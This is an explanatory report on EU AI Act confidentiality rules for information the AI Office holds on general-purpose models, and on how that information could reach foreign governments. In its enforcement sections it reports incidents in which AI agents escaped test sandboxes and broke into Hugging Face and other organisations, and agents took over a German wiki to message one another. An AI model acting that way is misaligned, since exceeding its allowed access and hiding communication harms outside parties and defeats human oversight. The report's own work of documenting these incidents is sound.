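# EU AI Office confidentiality rules and the sharing of AI model information with foreign governments

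## What does the AI Office know about AI models that the public does not?

The European Union (EU) adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), its general law on artificial intelligence, in June 2024, and the Act's obligations have taken effect in stages since then. Much of the Act concerns AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment or policing. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. A model's provider is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers have duties under Chapter V wherever they are based.

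The Act imposes heavier duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its most capable class. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), and the provider must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Commission can also designate a model itself, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. The risks are of large-scale harm, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control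 over AI.

The AI Office supervises the providers of all these models. It is part of the Commission, not a separate legal entity, so its powers legally belong to the Commission. The Office is fairly small. Shortly before its enforcement powers began, Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that the Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. What those officials learn could interest governments well beyond the EU. Article 78 of the Act restricts disclosure of this information, but Article 78(5) allows confidential information to be shared with regulators in countries outside the EU under set conditions. How much a foreign government could gain from that provision depends first on what information the Office holds.

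### The documents

The Office receives some information because the Act requires it, and some only because a provider has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025 that providers can follow to show compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out the safety and security commitments, which apply only to models with systemic risk. A provider that does not sign must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means, but it need not produce the specific reports that signatories have promised.

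| Source of information | Basis | When it reaches the Office |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Article 53 of the Act | When the Office asks for it |
| Safety and Security Framework | Code, Measure 1.4 | Within five business days of the provider's internal approval |
| Safety and Security Model Report | Code, Commitment 7 | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Serious-incident report | Article 55 of the Act; contents and deadlines in the Code, Commitment 9 | "Without undue delay"; for signatories, within two to 15 days |
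| Reply to a request for information | Article 91 of the Act | By the deadline in the request |
| Evaluation of the model | Article 92 of the Act | After a Commission decision requesting access |

Technical documentation is the broadest of these, since Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to draw it up unless an open-source exemption applies. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the article's wording as of 27 July 2026 and marks no part of it as changed by the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act that year. The documentation covers how the provider trained and tested the model, along with the evaluation results. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the provenance and curation of the training data, the computing power used for training, and energy consumption. For a model with systemic risk,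 the provider also includes its evaluation strategies and results and describes any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

Providers must keep this record current, but they hand it over only when the AI Office or a national authority requests it, so the Office may not have a given company's file. The open-source exemption covers models with a free licence and public weights (the numerical parameters that result from training), unless the model carries systemic risk. Under Measure 10.1, signatories of the Code keep further material ready for the Office, including detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations, and retain it for at least ten years after the model's release.

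The Framework describes how a signatory manages systemic risk in general. The Office receives it without having to ask, and Measure 1.4 provides for "unredacted" access with no exception. In the Framework, the signatory defines tiers of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and outlines the safety and security measures it would need at each tier. It also explains who inside the company is responsible for what, and whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on decisions to develop or release a model. The most sensitive entry is probably the signatory's estimate, for each risk with defined tiers, of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The signatory justifies this estimate with its assumptions and uncertainties, and both competitors and foreign ministries would learn a good deal from it.

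Each Model Report covers a single model in far more detail. Under Commitment 7, the signatory describes the model's architecture, capabilities, training method and data, and how people use it or are likely to use it, including its role in developing other models. The signatory also supplies the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything). It must justify in detail its conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

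To support their argument, signatories provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, an account of how they ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more if the Office asks. They compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers draw out the model's full abilities. They describe the security measures that protect the weights and the kinds of attacker those measures should stop. They also list the techniques and assets they intend to use to develop the model over the next six months, how its successors may differ, and any scaling laws, new architectures or training techniques that materially change the risks. A Model Report that follows the Code closely would therefore contain research plans as well as safety findings.

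Providers cannot withhold any of this from the Office on grounds of commercial secrecy. Measure 7.7 permits redactions only where "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require them, which includes the laws of a provider's home country as well as those of EU states. Two other provisions allow information to be left out of the report without redaction. Signatories include reports by external evaluators and security reviewers only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and small and medium-sized companies may give less detail to reflect their capacity. The national security exception appears for Model Reports but not for Frameworks. The reason is not obvious, although Frameworks describe general processes and are less likely to contain sensitive details such as the results of a test on weapons-related knowledge.

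A signatory may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and immediately receives an interim report. The interim report must contain the signatory's justification for proceeding and any material changes to the risk landscape. After release, the signatory must update the report when it has reason to think the justification no longer holds, and must send the Office the new version within five business days of confirming the update. It must also update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due for release in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed.

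Unlike Frameworks and Model Reports, incident reports rest on a statutory duty. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Office without undue delay, whether or not it has signed the Code. The Code sets deadlines that run from the moment the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. Providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The initial report gives the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the provider's response. A root-cause analysis follows, covering the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. Signatories update an unresolved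 case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of its resolution. They may redact these reports only as far as other EU law requires.

The Office also hears from people other than providers' compliance staff. When enforcement began, it opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with providers, a complaint tool, and a line for companies that build on someone else's model and suspect its provider of an infringement. These sources may prove valuable because nearly everything else described above is a company's account of its own model.

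### Questions and inspections

Where the standing documents leave gaps, the Commission can ask a provider for more information under Article 91. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation of enforcement, since the Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about what models can do and how their developers trained them. The Commission can fine a provider for incomplete or misleading answers. Sources differ slightly on what happens if a provider does not answer at all. Lawfare says the Commission can fine it, while Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the Commission must issue a further request before it can do so. The Scientific Panel can also ask the Commission to seek information that the panel needs for its work.

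Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model instead of relying on what the provider says about it. According to Lawfare, the Office can do this when the provider's answers to a request have proved insufficient or when the Scientific Panel has issued a qualified alert about systemic risk. The Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, who must meet the Act's secrecy requirements. The Act refers to access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software communicate with a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

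That phrase left a lot open, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), of 20 July, fills much of it in. Under its Article 2, the access that the Commission requests may extend to:

- the model through APIs, or "internal access";
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the state of the system during an interaction, which evaluators may both inspect and modify.

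Under the same article, access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and may go further. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. The Commission may also require it to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. In principle, EU officials could therefore examine a frontier model as closely as the engineers who built it, and the company might be unable to tell afterwards what they had looked at.

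The Commission's access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, and the Commission must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline in a formal decision. The regulation refers only to access and has no rule on whether the Commission may take a copy of the weights or the source code. An evaluation carried out on the provider's own machines might leave the Office with little more than test results and notes, and so without a copy of the weights that it could share with a foreign regulator.

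### What the Office has received

The record of what the Office has obtained is shorter than the list of what it may demand, partly because its power to compel is so recent. Until August 2026 the Office relied on cooperation. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. Cooperation could be slow, however. Anthropic agreed to share its Mythos model with the EU only in June, by which time the EU had been asking for months, according to The Next Web.

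The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. They include fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Two incidents disclosed the month before illustrated the risks. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Anthropic also announced in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems.

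The Office apparently knew of both incidents before the public did. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned news report, quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that both providers had informed the Commission bilaterally before the incidents became public. The sourcing is thin, though Foo's Reuters article, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, confirms that the Commission was in talks with both companies that day.

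The first formal requests for information, titled "Simple request for information", went out on 24 August. Mätzler considers the title an understatement. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions had gone to only some developers of the most advanced models, because the Office was already in close dialogue with several of them. She wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Separate questions on copyright went to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP news agency report, notes that the Commission named none of the recipients and that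 such requests are a step before any formal investigation.

The clearest public confirmation so far that the Office has received a particular document came in September, after a different OpenAI incident. Researchers had found that OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when. The date matters because the incident happened in the spring and OpenAI acknowledged it publicly only on 5 September. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI has explained which deadline in the Code applied, if any did. Nobody had demonstrated a theft or measurable harm, and the Code has no obvious deadline for misbehaviour without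 harmful consequences.

In another case, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the Office was aware of a security incident known as "RubyGems" and was in contact with OpenAI, which had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Officials may learn a great deal from such contact, but it does not guarantee them the root-cause analysis and chain of events that a report under the Code contains.

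During the autumn the Commission returned to the July break-ins. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Scientific Panel contributed questions after a special meeting on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming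 technically harder to monitor. It is unclear whether it asked for this in the October requests or later.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents like this. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European policy institute cep, concludes that the reporting duties in Article 55 apply only to models on the market and that the exemption leaves a regulatory gap. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The people who spoke to Bloomberg about the Commission's plans suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal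 research.

The Code (Samwald et al.) offers some support for a wide reading, because it commits signatories to managing risk throughout a model's life, including its development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the Act, and the exemption would be a serious obstacle for the Office if a provider had not signed. The Office is therefore least sure of getting information about models that exist only inside the companies, which are also the models outsiders know least about. So far the argument has not stopped the Commission from getting information, since both companies answered its questions.

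As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. This implies that it had not yet used its power to evaluate either company's models in connection with the incidents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk, which suggests that the Office is still working out how to conduct such close inspections.

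The Office is therefore confirmed to hold only OpenAI's report on the wiki, the two companies' replies and, if Euronews is right, the documents they had volunteered earlier. OpenAI has signed the Code in full, so it should also have delivered a Framework and Model Reports, but the Commission has not published a list of what signatories have sent or what technical documentation it has requested. Civil society groups and researchers, in an open letter that Uuk summarises, complained that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them, for example on computing power and evaluation results. A formal investigation would not by itself give the Office new means of checking them, because Article 5 of Regulation 2026/1755 already allows the Commission to request information and evaluate models before it opens proceedings.

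## Who must keep the information secret, and how?

Article 78 of the AI Act covers everyone who handles this material inside the EU system, and most of them must also obey at least one other secrecy rule. According to *Recital 167*, which explains the duty, confidentiality should ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between EU and national authorities. Providers' trust presumably matters too, since a company that expects its research plans to leak will write a less detailed Model Report.

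Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 113(b), which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets out in its amended form, gives that date for both Article 78 and Chapter V. The banner on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* instead gives 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The enforcement powers came a year after Article 78, as Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) pointed out, so Article 78 at first protected information that the Commission could not yet force providers to supply.

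The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 78. The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) skip from Article 77 to Article 95, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows Article 78 with its original wording.

### What Article 78 requires

The first paragraph binds the Commission, the market surveillance authorities that police AI systems in each member state, the notified bodies that certify some high-risk systems before sale, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". All of them must respect the confidentiality of what they learn in carrying out their tasks, and must protect five interests in particular:

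- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- information that EU or national law classifies.

Only the first of these interests belongs to the provider. Even if a provider were willing to publish a test result about biological weapons, the Office could still withhold its own copy on security grounds.

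The first item has an exception that is easy to misread as a licence to release source code. Trade secrets and source code lose this protection in the cases listed in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, a 2016 EU law that gives companies remedies against people who unlawfully obtain, use or disclose their secrets. Under Article 5, a court must reject a company's claim if the disclosure was an exercise of free expression, including press freedom, or if it revealed wrongdoing and the person acted to protect the general public interest. The same applies if workers told their representatives something those representatives needed to know, or if the disclosure protected a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

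The exception most clearly benefits an employee who reports a provider's misconduct. Article 87 of the Act separately applies the EU's whistleblower directive to anyone who reports an infringement. The exception helps an AI Office official much less, because it qualifies only the first of the five interests and leaves the official's wider duty of professional secrecy in place. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, read the exception more broadly, as permitting disclosure that EU law requires or that protects a legitimate interest. The last case in Article 5 is vague enough to give their reading some support.

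Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk posed by AI systems and for exercising their powers. They must put adequate cybersecurity measures in place and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

The limit on requests does not obviously cover a Model Report, because a signatory of the Code sends it without a request from the Office. The deletion duty does cover it, but has no fixed period and may be weak in practice. Under the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission has five years to fine a provider for an infringement, and each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to ten years in total. For much of that time, an official could reasonably argue for keeping an old Model Report as possible evidence.

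The third paragraph restricts the disclosure of information exchanged in confidence between national authorities, or between them and the Commission. Before disclosing it, the holder must consult the authority that supplied it and the deployer, meaning the body that uses the AI system. This applies where police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use certain high-risk systems and disclosure would jeopardise public and national security interests. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether those conditions limit the whole duty or only the part about the deployer. In either case, the authority consulted cannot veto the disclosure. The exchange also excludes sensitive operational data, such as details that could compromise a criminal investigation.

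A stricter rule applies when law-enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities are themselves the providers of such a system: the technical documentation must stay on their premises. The market surveillance authority can see it immediately on request or obtain a copy, but only staff with the appropriate security clearance may read it. Companies that develop general-purpose models have no comparable right to keep documents on their own premises, and Article 78 does not require an authority to consult a company before passing its information on.

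Despite the first three paragraphs of Article 78, the fourth preserves the rights and duties of the Commission, member states and notified bodies to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". It also preserves duties to provide information under national criminal law. It creates no new powers. If the Office learned that a model was helping someone to attack hospitals, Article 78 would not prevent it from using an existing channel to warn national authorities. The fifth and last paragraph concerns regulators outside the EU.

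### How model information comes under the rule

Much of Article 78 seems written for AI systems, so Chapter V, which covers general-purpose AI models, expressly links to it. Article 53(7) applies Article 78 to all information obtained under Article 53, including trade secrets, and Article 55(3) does the same for the extra duties on models with systemic risk, such as incident reporting. The Code sets out the detailed form of Frameworks and Model Reports, so Recital (d) of its safety and security chapter adds that the Office will treat what signatories send it in accordance with Article 78.

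A recital in a voluntary code that companies sign probably could not bind the Commission by itself. This matters little because Article 78(1) already covers any information that an authority obtains in carrying out its tasks, which should include a whistleblower's message or a remark in a phone call with a provider.

Article 78 probably protects what a provider volunteers about a model that exists only inside the company, even if the exemption for research and development in Article 2(8) takes that model outside the Act. Article 2(8) exempts the company's research activity, whereas Article 78 depends on what the authority was doing when it received the information, and the Commission was supervising providers when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the July break-ins. If a court disagreed, the Commission's officials would still owe professional secrecy under the EU treaties.

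### One test result, reader by reader

Suppose a signatory tests a new model with its safeguards removed and finds that the model gives novices substantial help in planning work with a dangerous pathogen. The company concludes that its safeguards make the risk acceptable, releases the model in the EU and describes the test in its Model Report.

The first reader is an official in the AI Office, who is bound by both Article 78 and professional secrecy. Neither confines the result to the Office. Article 78 binds the whole Commission, of which the Office is only one part. It does not prevent a Commission official who works on trade from seeing the result, though that official would have the same duty not to disclose it. Any barrier between departments has to come from the Commission's internal security rules.

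The Omnibus more explicitly limits the use of information about AI systems that the Office supervises directly, such as a chatbot built by the same company as its underlying model. Under the new Article 75a(8), officials may use information collected with the powers in that article "only for the purpose of this Regulation". Article 78 does not state this limit as plainly for information about models, although its second paragraph links deletion to the purpose for which the information was obtained.

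The Office may then want advice from the Scientific Panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the panel's experts to sign a declaration of confidentiality, observe professional secrecy and follow the Commission's rules on classified and sensitive information. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of an EU country or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, the non-EU members of the European Economic Area. On a panel of 60, that leaves at most 12 places for nationals of other countries, including Switzerland.

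For most tasks the Commission may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. When the panel needs information from a provider, the procedure is as follows:

1. At least a third of the members, or 20 of the 60, authorise the rapporteur to ask for it.
2. The Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, with regard to trade secrets.
3. If it agrees, the Commission may obtain the information from the provider.
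4. The rapporteur declares that the information will serve only the stated purpose, and describes how the readers will keep it safe.
5. The Office gives the rapporteur and contributors access by secure means for a limited time, unless it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

This procedure covers information that the Commission obtains at the panel's request. The regulation has no similar procedure for a Model Report that the Office already holds, though the experts' duty of confidentiality would apply in both cases.

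The regulation does not bar an American or British member from serving as rapporteur, but the Commission considers security concerns when it assigns tasks. Experts serve in a personal capacity and, as the Future of Life Institute notes, neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. An American professor on the panel could therefore lawfully read the test result but not describe it to officials in Washington. The Commission publishes the members' names and CVs, so a foreign intelligence service would know whom to approach.

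The three-reader limit is harder to keep if the panel decides to issue a qualified alert about the model. An alert needs majority support from members and must describe the relevant facts, so up to 60 people could vote on a text based on a result that only three of them have seen. The regulation does not specify how much of the result the draft alert may contain.

The next readers are the member states' representatives on the AI Board, which coordinates how national governments and the Commission apply the Act. The Office must inform the Board before it acts on an alert, consult it before evaluating a model, and tell it about measures such as requests for information. The Office also reports regularly to the Board on the panel's requests for assistance. None of these provisions gives the Board the Model Report itself. Still, a consultation would have little purpose if the Office could not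 explain why it wanted to evaluate the model, so the gist of the result might well reach all 27 national governments. Article 78 would then apply to the representatives too, because they are involved in applying the Act.

If the Office wants an outside evaluator to repeat the test, Article 3 of Regulation 2026/1755 applies. The evaluator must promise to keep sensitive information confidential in accordance with Article 78 and must observe professional secrecy. Like an authority, the evaluator must collect only necessary data, protect it and delete it. The Commission must assess the evaluator's information security before the appointment and can end the appointment if the protection later proves inadequate.

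The checks on evaluators' independence are narrower and concern independence from AI companies. The Commission looks at shared ownership, management, staff or resources, at previous appointments as its evaluator, and at contracts with providers over at least the past 12 months. Article 3 does not mention ties to a foreign government, and the four-fifths rule for the panel does not extend to evaluators whom the Commission recruits by other means. The provider may object to an evaluator only if the person fails the Act's criteria for experts, which concern competence and independence from providers. A provider worried about an evaluator's links to a foreign ministry would therefore depend on the Commission to treat them as a security problem.

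National regulators can ask the AI Office for information about an AI model in limited circumstances. Under Article 75(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a market surveillance authority may send the Office a reasoned request if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system without information about the underlying model and has made all appropriate efforts to get it. The Office must reply within 30 days with whatever it considers relevant to whether the system complies, and the authority must protect the reply's confidentiality under Article 78.

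An inspector examining a recruitment tool built on the model would not need the pathogen test, so the Office could leave it out. Inspectors will probably make few such requests for some time, because the European Parliament and Council postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems connected with regulated products. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, may ask a national authority for information it has received if they need it for their work. They must then follow Article 78 too.

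An inspector's position in Norway is less certain. Regulations 2025/454, 2026/1755 and 2026/1744 are all labelled "Text with EEA relevance", which marks them as suitable for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. They bind those countries only after the EEA Joint Committee, in which the three countries and the EU take decisions together, has added them to the EEA Agreement. The label does not show whether the Committee has done so. Once it has, Norwegian authorities would in principle use Article 75(3) as EU authorities do, subject to any changes the Committee agrees. Until then, Norway is a third country for the purposes of the Act, even though a Norwegian expert on the Scientific Panel counts towards the European four-fifths.

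### When the Commission opens proceedings

In formal proceedings, the lawyers and experts of the company that the Commission accuses also read the information. In the example, a case against the provider would reveal little, since the provider wrote the test result. The risk arises when the Commission uses one company's information in a case against another. It might, for instance, use the test to show that a rival should have examined its own model more carefully.

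Under Article 8 of Regulation 2026/1755, the rival cannot see the file until the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. It then receives the documents mentioned in those findings, with business secrets removed. Only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full, unredacted file, on terms that the Commission sets by decision. They may not share the documents or their contents with their client, and may use them only in that case or in related proceedings under the Act. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from them if the likely harm to the company that supplied it outweighs the document's importance to the defence.

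These outside advisers cannot be employees of the accused company when the Commission sets the terms. An adviser who joins that company or one of its competitors during the investigation, or in the three years after it, must inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. The regulation does not forbid the move, even though an engineer who has read the documents would still remember how a rival trains its models.

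The advisers also do not have to work in the EU. A provider based in San Francisco could name its American lawyers, who might then hold confidential EU documents within the jurisdiction of American courts. The Commission can reduce this risk by allowing access to some or all of the file only at its own premises. The right of access does not cover correspondence and internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board, the Scientific Panel and national authorities, except for anything the Commission needs to disclose to prove an infringement.

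Article 9 covers confidential material more generally, and by default the Commission does not disclose it. The Commission can ask a company to mark what it considers secret, justify the claim for each document, and supply a redacted version with a short description of each redaction. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

The Commission may also disclose information against a company's wishes if it thinks the information was never confidential, or if there is "an overriding interest in its disclosure". It must first tell the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least one week after notification. The company therefore has a short period to ask the EU courts to stop the disclosure.

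Regulation 2026/1755 does not define an overriding interest or specify who may receive the information. Its fourth recital suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of an accused company's right to defend itself, since it directs the Commission to weigh that need against the harm from disclosing each document. But Article 9 is not limited to that right, and the Commission could try to rely on a different interest, such as public safety.

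These rules apply only to information obtained for proceedings that the Commission has formally opened. It has not yet opened any against OpenAI or Anthropic, so the documents and replies they have supplied are not protected by Article 9's week of notice. They are also not subject to its rule that anyone who volunteers documents for proceedings agrees that the accused company's advisers may be given access to them. It is unclear whether Article 9 would apply to documents gathered before proceedings opened if the Commission later moved them into a case file.

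### Professional secrecy and the remedies for a breach

Before any proceedings begin, the main protection beyond Article 78 is Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It forbids members of EU institutions and committees, officials and other staff from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies, their business relations or their costs. The duty continues after they leave their posts.

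In *Bank Austria* (2006), the EU's General Court set out three conditions for information to qualify. The information must be known only to a limited number of people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm to the person who provided it or to others, and the interests that disclosure could harm must objectively deserve protection. The pathogen test would very likely meet all three.

Article 78 has no penalty of its own for a leak, so the consequences depend on who was responsible.

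| Person responsible | Main duty | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Commission official | Article 78 and Article 339 | Disciplinary action; possible damages claim against the EU |
| Scientific Panel member | Regulation 2025/454, Article 13 | Dismissal or other appropriate measures |
| Outside evaluator | Regulation 2026/1755, Article 3 | End of the appointment if protection was inadequate |
| National official | Article 78 and national law | Depends on the member state |
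| Accused company's outside adviser | Regulation 2026/1755, Article 8, and the terms of disclosure | No penalty specified in the regulation |

A company that learns of a planned disclosure is in the strongest position, because it can ask the EU courts to annul the decision and to suspend it in the meantime. In *AKZO Chemie* (1986), a competition case, the Commission had given a company's documents to a complainant. The Court of Justice held that the Commission should first have taken a reasoned decision and given the company an opportunity to challenge it in court. The notice period in Article 9 appears to apply that principle. A provider could also invoke it before any proceedings open, although the Court developed it for disclosure to a complainant and might not extend it to every other recipient.

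After a leak, the company can claim damages from the EU under Article 340 of the same treaty. It must prove a sufficiently serious breach, actual loss and a causal link between them. Stanley Adams won a claim of this kind in 1985. While working for the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, he had given the Commission documents about the company's anti-competitive conduct. The Commission later handed copies to Roche, which helped the company identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. The Court of Justice held the Commission liable but halved the compensation because Adams had failed to take some precautions.

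An AI company would find the loss harder to prove. If a rival adopted a training technique described in a leaked Model Report, the company would have to show that the rival had not discovered it independently, and then put a price on the lost advantage. Even if the company won damages, they would not make the technique secret again.

### Do companies get to keep too much secret?

Some critics fear the opposite, that companies will use Article 78 to obstruct the regulator. In *Secrecy Without Oversight* (July 2025), Gauci argues that authorities must meet a demanding test of strict necessity, while a company can often block access simply by asserting that something is confidential. Regulators might have to go to court to see the material, and in the meantime providers could redact or withhold documents. Gauci also complains that the Act has no secure procedure for examining sensitive material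 or resolving disputes about it.

This is mostly wrong as a reading of Article 78. Gauci quotes the article as saying that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but those words do not appear in it. The phrase "strictly necessary" does appear, but it limits what authorities may request and is not a test for disclosure. More importantly, Article 78 applies to people who already have the information. It restricts what authorities pass on, but gives a provider no right to withhold material it has a duty to supply. Margoni and King make this point when they call confidentiality under the Act "reactive".

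The Commission's powers to fine providers for incomplete answers and to demand source code and weights also weigh against Gauci's position, as does the Code's bar on commercial redactions in Model Reports. Regulation 2026/1755, published a year after Gauci's article, supplies some of the procedures that Gauci found missing. Gauci wanted companies to substantiate a claim of secrecy within 30 days or lose the right to resist disclosure to the regulator. Article 9 lets the Commission set its own deadline and ignore unsubstantiated claims, but these claims concern whether others may see the material, since the Commission already has it.

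The objection is still partly valid in two respects. First, a provider could delay its answer by arguing that a request goes beyond what is strictly necessary, particularly if the request concerns a model it has never released. Second, outside formal proceedings, Article 78 has no procedure for testing whether a document marked "confidential" should be. An official who can read the whole document has little reason to contest the marking, so an exaggerated claim harms people outside the Office, such as researchers or companies that build on the model.

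Margoni and King focus on those outsiders, especially copyright holders who want to know what a model was trained on. They warn that providers may label almost any dataset, annotation method or workflow as confidential business information. They would limit the term to trade secrets as defined in the Trade Secrets Directive, meaning information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. On their account, a vast collection of text from public websites would rarely qualify. The method a company used to select the text might qualify, and so might a specialised private dataset such as annotated medical images.

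They also want an authority, rather than the company, to have the final word on such claims. They and Gauci both rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), in which the Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring company could not use trade secrecy as a blanket reason to deny people an explanation of automated decisions, and that an authority or court had to weigh the competing interests in each case. The judgment concerned personal data, which individuals have a right to access. It applies to a Model Report only by analogy, because the AI Act gives the public no comparable right to see one.

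A narrower definition of a trade secret would affect the pathogen test result less than training data. The result is secret and the company guards it, but it is doubtful that secrecy gives an embarrassing safety finding commercial value. If it does not, the company's trade-secret claim fails. The Office could still keep the result confidential to protect public security, since a detailed account of what the model did could help someone repeat it.

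## What becomes public, and so reaches every foreign government?

A foreign government needs no agreement with the EU to read what a provider or the Commission publishes. The AI Act requires two publications about general-purpose AI models: a summary of each model's training content and a list of the models with systemic risk. Signatories of the Code of Practice also promise, under certain conditions, to publish shortened versions of their Frameworks and Model Reports. Anyone who lives in the EU can ask the Commission for other documents it holds, though it has good legal grounds to withhold most company files.

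### Training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. This applies to open-source models too, although most of them are exempt from the duty to keep technical documentation. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the provider must post the summary on its website and on every public channel through which it distributes the model by the time the model goes on the EU market.

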